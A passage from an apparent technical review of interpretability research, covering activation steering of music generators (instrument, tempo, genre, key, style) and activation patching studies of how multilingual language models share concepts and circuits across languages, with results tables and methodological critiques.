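SMITIN, the method of Koo and colleagues, adapts a technique that steers text models towards truthful answers. The text version chooses a fixed number of heads and pushes all of them equally at every step, which made the music change too abruptly. SMITIN instead weights each head by the accuracy a of its probe:

w = ((a − a_min) / (a_max − a_min))³

If accuracies ranged from 0.5 to 0.9, a head with an accuracy of 0.7 would get a weight of 0.125. SMITIN also intervenes only every fifth time step and pauses once the probes detect the instrument.

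The researchers trained the probes on between 5.7 and 13.1 hours of paired audio per instrument. For the steering experiments, they made the positive examples by mixing randomly paired instrument and backing tracks, so a probe could have partly learned to detect an instrument that doesn't fit the music. They then used the large version of MusicGen to continue three-second clips that lacked the target instrument, generating 1,000 pieces for each setting. The table gives averages for drums, bass, guitar and piano.

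| Method | Success rate | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Similarity to the opening clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 7.4% | 0.319 | 0.916 |
| Prompt to add the instrument | 12.8% | 0.350 | 0.900 |
| Constant steering | 49.9% | 0.420 | 0.896 |
| SMITIN | 23.3% | 0.336 | 0.913 |

SMITIN adds the target instrument less often than constant steering but stays closer to the original music. It outperformed prompting when MusicGen continued existing music, but not when MusicGen generated music from a text description. In that setting, asking for the instrument in the prompt succeeded 30.8% of the time and SMITIN succeeded 29.7% of the time, though doubling SMITIN's strength raised its rate to 39.5%.

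A higher success rate does not necessarily mean a better direction. Probes trained on only ten pairs of clips produced a success rate of 31.0%, compared with 23.3% for the full dataset, but also a larger Fréchet distance. Koo and colleagues suggest that the weaker probes made less confident predictions, so the intervention ran for longer.

### Directions for tempo, brightness and genre

Facchiano, Strano and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Patching for Interpretable Steering in Music Generation*, derived their directions from text prompts. Despite the title, they steer the model and do not replace vectors from one run with vectors from another. They wrote 100 prompts for fast music and 100 for slow music with the help of a language model, ran them through MusicGen-Melody, and averaged the internal vectors at the token that ends the prompt. The direction is the difference between the two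 averages, and they add it with an adjustable strength λ:

Δ = μ_fast − μ_slow,  h ← h + λΔ

They did the same for bright and dark timbre. They measured tempo with a beat tracker and brightness with the spectral centroid, which is the average frequency weighted by energy. The results come from 50 neutral prompts with λ = 1.25.

| Direction | Measure | Without steering | With steering | Fréchet distance |
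|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Beats per minute | 134.5 | 85.9 | 6.76 |
| Fast | Beats per minute | 134.5 | 176.0 | 4.64 |
| Bright | Spectral centroid | 1,799 | 2,161 | 1.78 |
| Dark | Spectral centroid | 1,799 | 1,077 | 3.49 |

These are large effects on properties that software can measure without a probe. At strengths above about 1.5, the Fréchet distance rose sharply and the music developed artefacts.

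Whether the first direction represents tempo is less certain. One of the slow prompts asks for a calm guitar tune with a "gentle, soothing vibe", and its fast counterpart asks for a lively and uplifting one. The average difference between such prompts includes energy and mood, which would also change the beats per minute. Prompts that differed only in a stated tempo would separate these explanations.

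Vectors from layers 10 to 18 had the strongest effects and pointed in similar directions. For the final results, however, Facchiano and colleagues added one layer's vector at every layer, so the table does not show that the middle layers alone control tempo or timbre.

Joe and colleagues applied steering to genre, which has no simple acoustic measure. They trained linear probes on the residual stream of MusicGen-small, using 900 ten-second clips each of rock, classical, electronic and jazz. To steer the model, they added a probe's weights to the residual stream before the layer where that probe worked best. They compared steering with prompting for the target genre. The figures are changes in the CLAP score, which runs from 0 to 1.

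| Transition | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rock to classical | +0.108 | +0.096 |
| Classical to electronic | +0.206 | +0.128 |
| Electronic to jazz | −0.036 | −0.088 |
| Jazz to rock | +0.152 | +0.047 |

According to CLAP, the music in the third row moved away from jazz, but the listeners disagreed. For that transition, the seven trained musicians among the 24 participants chose the steered version over the prompted one in 78.5% of trials, and the other participants did so in 69.6%. However, participants were asked to choose the more coherent blend of the two genres. This may have favoured steering, because the steered versions started from audio in the source genre, while the printed prompts describe only the target genre. The study does not measure damage to audio quality separately.

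### From the last token to an average over time

Many text methods read the vector at the last token, because that token has attended to the whole text and the model uses its vector to predict the next word. In MusicGen, the last position covers a fiftieth of a second of sound. Its vector has to predict the next slice, but it does not have to contain the scale or chord progression of the whole clip. The last time step was good enough for *SMITIN*, since an instrument such as drums is usually audible throughout a clip.

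In *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) trained probes for the large version of MusicGen on SynTheory, a dataset of synthetic clips with exact music-theory labels. They averaged the model's activation vectors over all time steps instead of using only the last token's vector. This raised mean performance across seven properties from 0.776 to 0.942. The gain was largest for scales (0.546 to 0.956) and small for tempo (0.959 to 0.985). Averaging discards the order of the vectors, which the paper lists as a limitation for scales, chord progressions and time signatures.

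Their method, MusicRFM, finds steering directions from the gradients of the probe. If gₙ is the gradient of the probe's prediction for clip n, it computes

M = (1/N) Σₙ gₙgₙᵀ

and takes the direction in which M is largest, meaning the one along which small changes affect the prediction most. These are gradients of the probe, not of MusicGen, so the calculation finds what the probe responds to and leaves open whether MusicGen responds to it too.

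Steering provides that test, and the answer varied with the property. The researchers generated 250 pieces for each target, at four strengths.

| Property | Chance | Prompt only | Weakest steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 0.083 | 0.436 | 0.231 | 0.824 |
| Chord type | 0.250 | 0.267 | 0.271 | 0.344 |
| Interval | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.121 | 0.223 |
| Scale | 0.143 | 0.190 | 0.154 | 0.176 |

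The paper's headline result for notes, an increase in accuracy from 0.23 to 0.82, compares weak with strong steering. A prompt that names the note reached 0.436, strong steering reached 0.824, and the two combined reached 0.952. The researchers measured these accuracies with their own probes, but a separate program that measures the energy of each pitch showed the same trend. The target note was the most prominent one in 36% of pieces with a prompt, 66% with strong steering and 85% with both.

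Strong steering towards a note degraded the output only slightly by the automatic measures. The CLAP score for the original text prompt was 0.303, compared with 0.332 for unsteered MusicGen, and the Fréchet distance rose from 0.113 at the weakest setting to 0.180 at the strongest. Steering towards a time signature worked much less well, with a distance of 0.492 and an accuracy of only 0.245, where chance is 0.125. Twelve listeners, judging both quality and adherence to the target, gave music steered towards a note an average score of 72.9 and unsteered music 57.1.

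Probe accuracy can rise as the music gets worse. When the researchers steered two properties at once, the probes' accuracy for notes reached 0.92, but the CLAP score fell to 0.133. They suggest the music became less varied, which made the notes easier for the probes to recognise.

### One changed note in a Bach chorale

Symbolic music allows much more exact experiments. In *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable*, Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham (2026) studied how Aria, a Transformer trained on notes, completes cadences in Bach chorales. A cadence is the chord sequence that closes a phrase. In C major, the chord G–B–D usually leads to the home chord, C–E–G. The researchers cut each chorale off before the home chord and lowered one note of the preceding chord by a semitone, which in C major changes B to B flat. In 184 major-key chorales, this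 reduced the share of continuations that reached the home chord from 87.5% to 51.4%.

The two versions differ in a single note, so they are as closely matched as the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts. The researchers replaced the last token's vector in the original run with the one from the edited run, one layer at a time. They counted the first generated note as a success if it belonged only to the chord expected after the edit, and as a failure if it belonged only to the original chord. They ignored all other notes.

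Patching had little effect in layers 0 to 5 and a growing effect from layer 6 onwards. As with the audio-language models of Chen, Huang and Lee, some increase is inevitable, so the informative result is the layer where it begins. Linear probes distinguished major from minor best at around layers 8 and 9 (82.1%). Their accuracy for the exact key rose only from about layer 10, reaching 65.5%.

The steering direction was the difference between the weights of two key probes. Without steering, 81% of cadences in major chorales reached the home chord. Steering towards the parallel minor (C minor for C major) led 57% of cadences to the minor home chord. Steering towards the relative minor (A minor for C major) led 32% to the relative minor's home chord. A major key and its relative minor share the same notes, and the probes often confused them, which may be why steering towards the relative minor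 had less effect.

At most 2.9% of the generated pieces had structural errors. The Fréchet Music Distance, a version of the distance for notes, rose from 80.3 to 85.4 for the relative minor and 106.7 for the parallel minor. The researchers consider both increases small, since Bach's own fugues lie 196 from the chorales. Part of each increase is intended, because ending a major chorale in minor is unlike Bach. The researchers chose the steering strength that gave the largest harmonic effect, so the percentages are somewhat optimistic.

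### Separating pitch from note length

The Multitrack Music Transformer stores each note's pitch and duration as separate fields, so the effect of steering can be read directly from the output. In *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control*, Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026) took 1,280 orchestral excerpts with high average pitch and 1,280 with low, and did the same for long and short notes. For each attribute, they added the difference between the two groups' average activations at every layer. At the strongest settings, average pitch rose by 15.5 semitones or fell by 29, and average note length rose from 7.5 to 38.1 ticks or fell to 3.1.

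High passages in the training data tend to have shorter notes, so the two directions overlap. Suppose the direction for higher pitch is p = (2, 0) and the one for longer notes is d = (−1, 2). Adding them gives (1, 2), so lengthening the notes cancels half of the rise in pitch. Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation removes from d the part that lies along p:

d⊥ = d − (d·p / ‖p‖²) p = (−1, 2) − (−2/4)(2, 0) = (0, 2)

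The sum is now (2, 2), which keeps the full change in pitch. The absolute cosine between these invented vectors is 0.45. For the model's actual vectors, it averaged 0.49 across layers and reached 0.81 in layer 3.

The practical benefit was small. Both properties moved in the intended direction in 88.5% of pieces, compared with 85.2% for plain addition. If the 1,600 test pieces were divided equally among the four methods compared, the difference is about 13 pieces out of 400, which could be chance. Removing the overlap from the pitch direction instead did worse than plain addition, at 82.7%, so orthogonalisation does not help in itself. Two directions at right angles in one layer can still affect each other's results because the later layers are not linear.

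Prokopiou and colleagues also steered against the musical context, for example towards low notes after a very high opening. Pitch moved in the intended direction in 93.4% of cases. However, they chose the most extreme openings, and music tends to come down after an unusually high passage anyway. The reported success rates don't include unsteered continuations, so we can't tell how often pitch would have moved that way without steering. They measured damage to the music by adding up deviations from typical pitch variety, scale use and rhythm, and treated totals up to 3 as coherent. The total was 1.33 when they steered long, low openings towards short, high notes, and 5.80 for the reverse.

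*Closing the Loop* (Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues, 2026) used a feedback controller to adjust steering strength during generation. This lowered the Fréchet Music Distance by 5% compared with constant steering through sparse features.

### A circuit for style

*Music Circuit* traces style to individual components of YuE2, a model that writes a score in text notation, then music tokens, and finally audio. The study used songs with the same lyrics in pop, metal, funk, blues and country styles. When the style tag was given to one stage at a time, about three quarters of the tag's effect came from the score-writing stage.

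A direction from a single position worked poorly, because the directions at the start of the score were almost at right angles to later ones. The study therefore averaged the difference the tag makes over all positions, giving more weight to those where the tag changes the next-token probabilities most. If the tag changes an activation by 4 where the weight is 0.9 and by 0 where it is 0.1, the weighted average is 3.6, while the unweighted average is 2. The resulting circuit has 560 components in the score stage (392 feed-forward neurons and 168 attention heads) and a similar set for the music tokens. During generation, the researchers added half of the averaged difference to these components and gave the model no style text.

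They generated 150 songs for each method from 15 new lyrics. CLAP and the language model Gemini 3.6 Flash then judged the style.

| Method | Correct style, CLAP | Correct style, Gemini | Songs cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No style text | 30 | 30 | – |
| Style prompt | 113 | 111 | – |
| Random components | 34 | 33 | – |
| One vector added at one layer | 118 | 120 | 23 |
| Circuit | 133 | 126 | 4 |

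The random components received changes of the same size, so the effect comes from the choice of components. The circuit did better than the single vector mostly because fewer of its songs were cut off, which counts as a failure. Among complete songs, CLAP recognised the style in 93% with the single vector (118 of 127) and 91% with the circuit (133 of 146).

Both judges had also helped select the songs from which the study derived the circuit, so the evaluation may favour steering by the features they respond to. Ratings from eleven listeners supported the circuit less strongly. They rated the circuit and the prompt well above the baseline, and preferred the prompt for styles other than pop, though not significantly. Songs made with the circuit were also longer, averaging 84 seconds compared with 66 for the prompt.

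### Locating concepts in audio diffusion models

Diffusion models start from noise and remove it from the whole clip in repeated steps, rather than predicting one token after another. Cross-attention layers supply the text prompt. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, patched three of these models (AudioLDM2, Stable Audio Open and Ace-Step). They took up to 256 captions per concept and replaced the relevant words, such as "violin" with "trumpet". During a run on the trumpet prompt, they replaced the keys and values of one cross-attention layer with those from the violin prompt, then measured the music's similarity to "violin". Both runs start from noise and a prompt, so there are no notes or words to align.

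A few neighbouring layers had most of the effect on instruments, voices, tempo, mood and genre. They were layers 7 and 8 of 24 in Ace-Step, 12 to 14 of 24 in Stable Audio Open, and 45 to 51 of 64 in AudioLDM2. Since the patch replaces what the prompt contributes, it shows where the text takes effect. The model may represent the sound of a violin in other layers. The same layers affect all these concepts, which is consistent with a general entry point for text. *Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* found that steering Stable Audio Open worked best in early layers. The two results may be compatible, because this method adds probe directions to the model's intermediate activations instead of swapping prompts, and a change in an early layer can influence all the later ones.

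Staniszewski and colleagues then steered Ace-Step towards nine concepts. To avoid rewarding methods that replace the music, they plotted the gain in similarity to the concept against how much of the original audio remained, and measured the area under the curve. Restricting a difference-of-means direction to the two important layers raised this area from 0.075 to 0.104 on one similarity model and from 0.046 to 0.065 on CLAP. An automatic quality score stayed at 6.79. Steering all the other layers mostly had little effect.

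The researchers note that such metrics only loosely track perceived quality, so they also collected 1,279 ratings from 32 listeners. Listeners judged which version added the concept without breaking the original music. They preferred the restricted version in 47% of comparisons and the unrestricted one in 15%, and the rest were ties. But restriction made results 21% to 25% worse for a method that changes the model's weights.

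### Notes and codec tokens

The symbolic studies are more precise because a researcher can change one note in the input and read the chord or pitch in the output. In MusicGen, lowering one note of a chord can alter codec tokens in all four codebooks, and no token stands for that note alone. The audio studies therefore change prompts or whole instrument tracks, and they need a recogniser to interpret the result.

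Symbolic models cannot show how a generator handles timbre or a singer's voice. YuE2 partly solves this problem, because its score shows the key and metre and its audio shows the instruments. Both kinds of model still require listeners to judge the results, since a correct chord can sound wrong in context.

### Successful steering and the model's own mechanism

Steering along a direction can change the music even if the model never normally uses that direction. Suppose tempo depends on x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is zero for every ordinary piece. Adding 3 to x₂ speeds the music up as much as adding 3 to x₁, although the model normally sets tempo through x₁ alone. Koo and colleagues may have found a real example. One of their probes distinguished real recordings from MusicGen's output with 96.2% accuracy, and steering along such directions raised the probes' realism scores for continuations. MusicGen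 was trained only on real music, so nothing in its training required it to tell the two apart.

Conversely, a property can be hard to steer even when a probe detects it easily. MusicRFM's probes identified scales with 95.6% accuracy, but steering them barely improved on chance. In the Multitrack Music Transformer, short and long notes were easiest to separate in layer 2, but steering note length worked best in layers 8 to 11. In Aria, steering along the direction for major and minor reduced the number of endings on the home chord from 110 to 58 without favouring any other chord, whereas steering along the key directions led to specific chords.

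Researchers have to remove a direction or component while the model is producing the property normally to show that the model uses it. *Music Circuit* does this by setting selected components to zero while the style tag is present. Removing 0.23% of the feed-forward neurons shifted the output about 80% as far as deleting the tag did, and removing random neurons had little effect. The evidence for attention heads is weaker, because removing random heads also damaged the output.

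Even these neurons do not account for all of the tag's effects. With a metal prompt, 93% of scores were in D sharp minor, but the circuit put half of its metal scores in C sharp minor. The circuit also never produced the 6/8 metre that the model writes for blues prompts. It matched the prompt's effect on instruments much more closely, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 across styles.

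## Interventions inside multilingual text models

Activation patching needs little adaptation for multilingual text models, because their tokens are readable and many prompts have one right answer. If results differ between two languages, the model may use different components for each, or patching may work poorly in one of them because its prompts do not line up or the model seldom answers correctly. Researchers therefore need evidence that patching works in both languages before they can conclude that the mechanisms differ.

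### Patching a concept from one language into another

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model stores a word's meaning separately from its language. They gave Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, prompts with five translated words as examples and a sixth word to translate. The task in the source prompt was to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the task in the target prompt was to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They replaced the vector at the last token of the target prompt with the corresponding vector from the source prompt, at one layer at a time, and checked which word the model predicted next.

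Two concepts and two output languages give four possible answers.

| Answer after the patch | What the last position holds at that layer |
|---|---|
| 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Neither the output language nor the concept yet |
| *limone* ("lemon" in Italian) | The output language, but not the concept |
| 书 ("book" in Chinese) | The concept, but not the output language |
| *libro* ("book" in Italian) | Both |

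Across 200 pairs of prompts, the main answer was the target word in Chinese up to layer 11, the target word in Italian from layers 12 to 16, and the source word in Italian after that. The model therefore determines the output language a few layers before it determines the concept.

This order is consistent with two explanations. The model may combine a shared concept with a separate signal for the output language. Or it may have a different representation of "book" for each language and, once it has computed the output language, translate directly from the German representation to the Italian one.

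To separate these accounts, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated. They averaged the vectors for "book" from prompts in several language pairs and inserted the average from a chosen layer onwards. They did not patch the end of the prompt, so the request for Chinese remained. Averaging keeps what the vectors share and can cancel what differs. Suppose the first entry of a vector identifies the word. If the vectors for "book" were (3, 1) in German and (3, −1) in Italian, the average would be (3, 0), which keeps that entry. If they were (3, 1) and (−3, 1), the average would be (0, 1), which loses it.

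The model answered 书 when the patch began at any layer up to 15, and the averaged vectors improved translation instead of harming it. Similar results in six other models support the shared-concept account. The order in which language and concept appear is less general, as Dumas and colleagues cite a study of factual recall in which the concept came first.

### How shared concepts develop in training

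In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) found that greater accuracy of shared concepts, compared with those from a single language, could explain only part of the improvement in translation after patching. They patched 256 pairs of nouns at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model of mainly European languages. In one example, the prompt asks for the French for Estonian *seelik* ("skirt"), and the patch holds an average representation of "mill" from Spanish–English and Polish–Russian prompts. The patch succeeds if the model writes *moulin*, the French for "mill".

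For the main tests, Körner and colleagues averaged over dozens of language pairs (42 when the target prompt asked for a translation from French into English). None of these pairs included English or either language of the target prompt. At most checkpoints and for most language pairs, the patched model was at least as accurate as the same model translating the source word normally. The first checkpoint came after about 48 billion of the 4 trillion training tokens, so they conclude that shared concepts arise early. However, accuracy was still low for some languages at that stage, which made normal translation easier to match.

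In one control, the patched vectors came from prompts that only copy an English word. When the output was English, these vectors worked best at first, but for Chinese and Russian output they were no better than the average over other languages. This is evidence against the idea that the shared concept is simply an English word. In a second control, the source prompts used the same language pair as the target prompt. Accuracy was no higher than for normal translation and often lower, which suggests that the patch does not completely erase the original word.

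Native speakers then examined the answers. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The unpatched model chose "avocado", while the patched model chose the expected answer, "attorney". Most languages have separate words for the two meanings, so an average over many languages keeps only the intended one. The unpatched model also copied French *tour* into English as "tour", while the patched model wrote "tower". Both changes raise an automatic translation score, although the patch mainly supplied the right sense or stopped the model from copying.

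Comparing patched with normal translation is also misleading for Swahili, which was not in EuroLLM's training data. The model fails to translate most Swahili words, but the patch replaces the Swahili word with a concept from languages the model knows. Better translation with the patch therefore shows that the model can write the answer in English, but gives little evidence of how it represents Swahili.

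Accuracy for lower-resource languages rose in the last tenth of training, when developers added sentences aligned across many languages. Körner and colleagues suggest that this data improved the alignment. But the share of high-quality text rose from 9% to 34.4% at the same time, so either change could be responsible.

### The same circuit in English and Chinese

Concept patching shows that a model can use a vector from one language when processing another, but it doesn't show which components process that vector. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared circuits in English and Chinese. Their prompts introduce two people, such as Susan and Mary, then mention Susan again and stop before naming the person she hands a drink to. The correct continuation is "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 had found a circuit for this task in which some attention heads detect the repeated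 name, others stop later heads from attending to it, and those later heads copy the remaining name.

The small version of BLOOM preferred the right name in 100% of the English examples and 95% of the Chinese ones, which was accurate enough for a comparison. The researchers recorded how often each head made a large contribution. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 between English and Chinese, compared with 0.48 between this task and an unrelated one in English. Sentence pattern may explain some of the gap, because the Chinese sentences were translations, while the unrelated task used a different pattern. Further tests gave stronger evidence that largely the same heads did the same jobs in both languages.

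Two models trained separately, GPT-2 on English and a version of CPM on Chinese, also developed similar circuits. Their heads are in different places but do similar things and connect in similar ways. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* (2026) reports that inserting vectors from one monolingual model directly into another changes the second model's predictions in ways that fit the vectors' meaning. This is even more surprising because the models share an architecture but no data, vocabulary or parameters, and nothing in their training forces them to store similar meanings in the same coordinates.

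Zhang and colleagues then chose a task in which English and Chinese grammar differ. A prompt such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" calls for "walked" in English, but the Chinese verb keeps the same form. In Qwen2-0.5B, one set of heads copied the verb in both languages. Two other heads promoted past-tense forms and mattered mainly in English. Before ablation, the model ranked the right answer first for 36 of 62 verbs in English and 16 in Chinese. Ablating the last few feed-forward layers reduced these counts to 11 and 15. The model therefore uses shared components to copy the verb and adds a step to change its form when the grammar requires it.

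### Subject–verb agreement in 29 languages

Resck and colleagues note that most studies of multilingual circuits examine individual cases, such as subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) extends the study of agreement to 29 languages and five model families. In 24 of the languages, the tested verb forms change with the subject. Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish have no such change, and English has it only in the third person singular.

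Every prompt consists of "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense", a pronoun and the start of the verb. For Spanish *meter* ("to put"), the clean prompt might end in *Yo met*, where the right ending is *-o*, and the corrupted one in *Tú met*, where it is *-es*. The researchers copied one attention head's output at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured the effect in two ways. Target-logit recovery is the increase in the logit of the right ending. Minimal-pair recovery is the normalised score from the Eiffel Tower example, based on Δ, the logit of the clean ending minus that of the corrupted one. The two measures can disagree, as these invented values show.

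| Run | Logit for *-o* | Logit for *-es* | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Head A patched | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| Head B patched | 7 | 7.5 | −0.5 |

Both heads raise the right ending by 1. Head A raises the wrong ending just as much, so its minimal-pair recovery is 0. Head B raises the right ending by 1.5 relative to the wrong one, so its recovery is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25.

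Gidi and colleagues compared pairs of languages within a model by correlating the scores of all heads. Among languages with agreement, the average correlation for minimal-pair recovery was 0.59, ranging from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the change of subject. The correlations were lower and more variable for target-logit recovery, so languages share more of the mechanism for choosing between endings than of the wider process that makes a verb form likely. The researchers ignored the sign of each score, so a head that promotes the right ending in one language and suppresses it in another counts as shared.

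Correlations between languages with agreement and those without it were clearly lower. English was in between, and in all six models it was more similar to the languages with agreement in the third person singular. This comparison within English is useful because the language and model stay the same and only the verb's need for an ending changes.

A low correlation for Swedish is harder to interpret. Swedish verbs do not change with the subject ("speak" and "speaks" are both *talar*), so the clean and corrupted prompts have the same right answer and patching has little to restore. If most of the remaining variation in the Swedish scores is noise, they will not correlate with the scores for any language, including Swedish scores from a new set of verbs. Correlating the scores from two halves of one language's prompts would show how high the correlation between languages could be.

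Gidi and colleagues also found that the top heads gave about 29% of their attention to the pronoun in languages with agreement, compared with 18% in languages without it. Heads that ranked in the top 20 for two languages divided their attention between the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else in almost the same way, with a similarity of about 0.93. A high similarity is unsurprising, because most attention goes to "everything else" in any case. Even the average profiles for languages with and without agreement, which the study treats as different, have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

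In BLOOM, the similarity between languages tended to increase over training, so languages seem to come to share agreement heads gradually. The study covers only attention heads, but Zhang and colleagues found part of the English-specific step in feed-forward layers. A model could therefore use most of the same agreement heads for two languages and still produce the ending differently in each.

### English vectors in failing runs

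If languages share a mechanism, a vector from a successful English run might correct a failure in another language. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can you map it to English?*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Belebele, a set of reading questions in 122 languages. They selected questions that the model answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language, then patched the vector from the English run into the other run.

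The researchers chose multiple-choice questions for two reasons. First, translations of a passage differ in length, but every prompt ends in the same format, so its last two tokens correspond across languages. Second, the answers are the same Latin letters in every language, which allows a control that is difficult to build for free text. A vector from the English prompt may correct the answer simply because it already contains the letter B, so the researchers also patched in vectors from unrelated English questions whose answer was B.

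Patching the second-to-last token at layer 14 corrected 102 of the 148 Italian failures (68.9%), including 61 (41.2% of the failures) that the control did not correct. The control is necessary because a vector from an unrelated question was enough to correct the other 41. Patching the last token in the final layer corrects almost every answer, but this is inevitable, as it was in the audio-language models.

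The 61 corrections show that the English vector carries information about the specific question and that the Italian run can use it. Ravisankar and colleagues conclude that the failures arise because the model does not align Italian well with English. But a vector from any run that answered the question correctly might help, whatever its language. The reported totals imply that the model answered 49 questions correctly in Italian but wrongly in English. Patching Italian vectors into those English runs would test whether English has a special role.

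### Matched and shuffled patches

Qian and Scherrer separated language from content with a similar control. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, for example from Hindi into English but not from Kashmiri into Chinese. They then patched the vector at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, layer by layer. The replacement came from one of three sources:

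- a matched patch uses the good run on the same sentence, so it can supply both its content and the output language;
- a shuffled patch uses the good run on a different sentence, so it can supply the output language but not the right content;
- a mean patch uses the average of all good runs.

In a fourth condition, they kept the original vector and added the average difference between good and bad runs.

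The clearest results come from 980 cases in which the good run translated into English. The table shows the gain in chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with the English reference translation. The model, Gemma 3 4B, has 34 layers.

| Patched layer | Matched | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 17 | 36.1 | 31.8 |

At layer 16, most outputs switch to English whichever sentence the patch comes from. The shuffled patch can raise the score because it replaces only one vector, and the model still processes the right sentence at the other positions. With only matched patches, the jump at layer 16 would have looked like a transfer of content. The matched patch starts to outperform the shuffled one at layer 17, so the vector carries usable information about the particular sentence only from layer 17 on.

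In a second group of cases, both runs translate into the same language, for example from Hindi and from Kashmiri into English, so the output language does not switch. At layer 17, the matched patch improved the translation by 1.8 points, while the shuffled patch made it worse by 2.4. The shuffled patch inserts a vector with the wrong content, which one would expect to do harm if the model uses that content.

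On Belebele, patching began to work at the same layer. Accuracy with matched patches rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with shuffled patches stayed at about the 25% expected by chance. This result is less specific than the translation result because a shuffled patch usually comes from a question with a different answer letter, so the matched patch could succeed by supplying only the letter. Shuffling only among questions with the same answer letter, as Ravisankar and colleagues did, would rule this out.

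The order was the same in two other models, although the switch to English was more gradual in Llama.

| Model | Switch to English | Content | Choice of another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (32 layers) | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The evidence for the last column is weaker. When the good run translated into English, patching switched 68% to 94% of outputs. It switched at most 12% when the good run translated from Norwegian to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian, so the layer listed for these pairs is based on only a few cases. Logit lens results support that layer, since Cyrillic and Chinese tokens become more probable from around layer 24 in Gemma. Qian and Scherrer also group English with other well-resourced languages in Latin script, so the early signal may not be specific to English.

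This order seems to conflict with the results of Dumas and colleagues, who could switch the output from Chinese to Italian before the concept arrived. Differences in measurement may explain the conflict. Dumas and colleagues scored only the first token after the patch. Qian and Scherrer judged the whole translation but applied the patch only while the model generated the first token. After that, the model could return to the language of the five examples in the prompt. Norwegian and Swedish sentences can also begin with the same word, so a successful patch might have no visible effect. Patching at every generated token would show how much of the delay comes from patching only the first.

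### The heads that carry the output language

Other work has located part of the language signal in individual heads. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used English passages and their translations into French, German, Italian and Spanish. In the clean run, the context and continuation were in the same language, such as German. In the corrupted run, the continuation was still in German but the context was in English. They replaced each head's output in the corrupted run with that head's average over all clean runs, and measured how much more likely the first token of the continuation became. Like the mean patch, this averaging removes most of the content of any one passage.

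A few heads produced most of the effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Gaperon, a French and English model family, five to eight of the ten most important heads for one language were also in the top ten for another. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on either, was between 0.33 and 0.67. Random lists would have an index below 0.01.

Ablating some of these heads made the models much worse at predicting German text but had no significant effect on French in the two larger ones. The same heads can therefore respond to two languages but be necessary for predicting only one. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default for Gaperon because it makes up so much of the training data. All four languages are European and use the Latin alphabet, so these maps do not show whether the models would use the same heads for Hindi or Chinese.

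### Why a shared mechanism can seem absent

#### Tokenisation

Patching needs two prompts whose tokens line up and, in most studies, an answer that depends on one token. Gidi and colleagues therefore kept only verbs whose two forms differ only in the last token. Spanish *meto* and *metes* qualify because the tokeniser splits them into *met-o* and *met-es*. *Conozco* and *conoces* ("I know" and "you know") don't, because they become *con-oz-co* and *con-oces*. Patching the prediction of the last token would miss the part of the conjugation that the model determines when it predicts *-oz-*. The model may use the same heads for both verbs, but including *conocer* would make the measured effect smaller.

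Filtering avoids this error but changes the sample. Which verbs remain depends on the tokeniser, so two models can be tested on different verbs for the same language. Verbs whose stems change, as in *conozco*, are more likely to drop out. The filter, combined with a check that the model answered correctly, removed five of the original 34 languages entirely, including Irish, Welsh and Persian. The missing results are not evidence that the model handles these languages differently.

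Scoring by the first token of the answer can also mislead. Körner and colleagues point out that "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token, so a wrong word can count as right. Scoring this way can reject a correct synonym too. Dumas and colleagues accepted several translations of each word, such as *magasin* and *boutique* for "shop", and excluded cases where competing answers shared a first token. Körner and colleagues tried the same multilingual dictionary but found its synonym lists too broad, with street names for LSD under "acid". They scored whole words instead and had native speakers check the answers.

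#### Missing minimal pairs

A minimal pair requires a contrast that the language expresses. Chinese has no counterpart to "walk" and "walked", so Zhang and colleagues could not patch between the two forms or calculate how often the model preferred the right one. They instead compared the languages with information flow routes, a method that needs only one input and estimates how much each head adds to the residual stream. This method tends to find larger circuits than patching does, including general-purpose heads, so using patching in English and information flow routes in Chinese would probably give different circuits even if the model used the same one. A fair comparison has to use one method for both languages.

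#### Weak performance

Poor performance makes normalised scores unstable. If the clean and corrupted runs differ by 6 logits, a chance variation of 0.1 changes a head's recovery score by less than 0.02. If the model can barely predict the right ending and the runs differ by only 0.2 logits, the same variation changes the score by 0.5. The resulting map of important heads is mostly noise and will not match the map for English. Keeping only the examples that the model answers correctly reduces the problem, but the results then describe the easiest words in that language.

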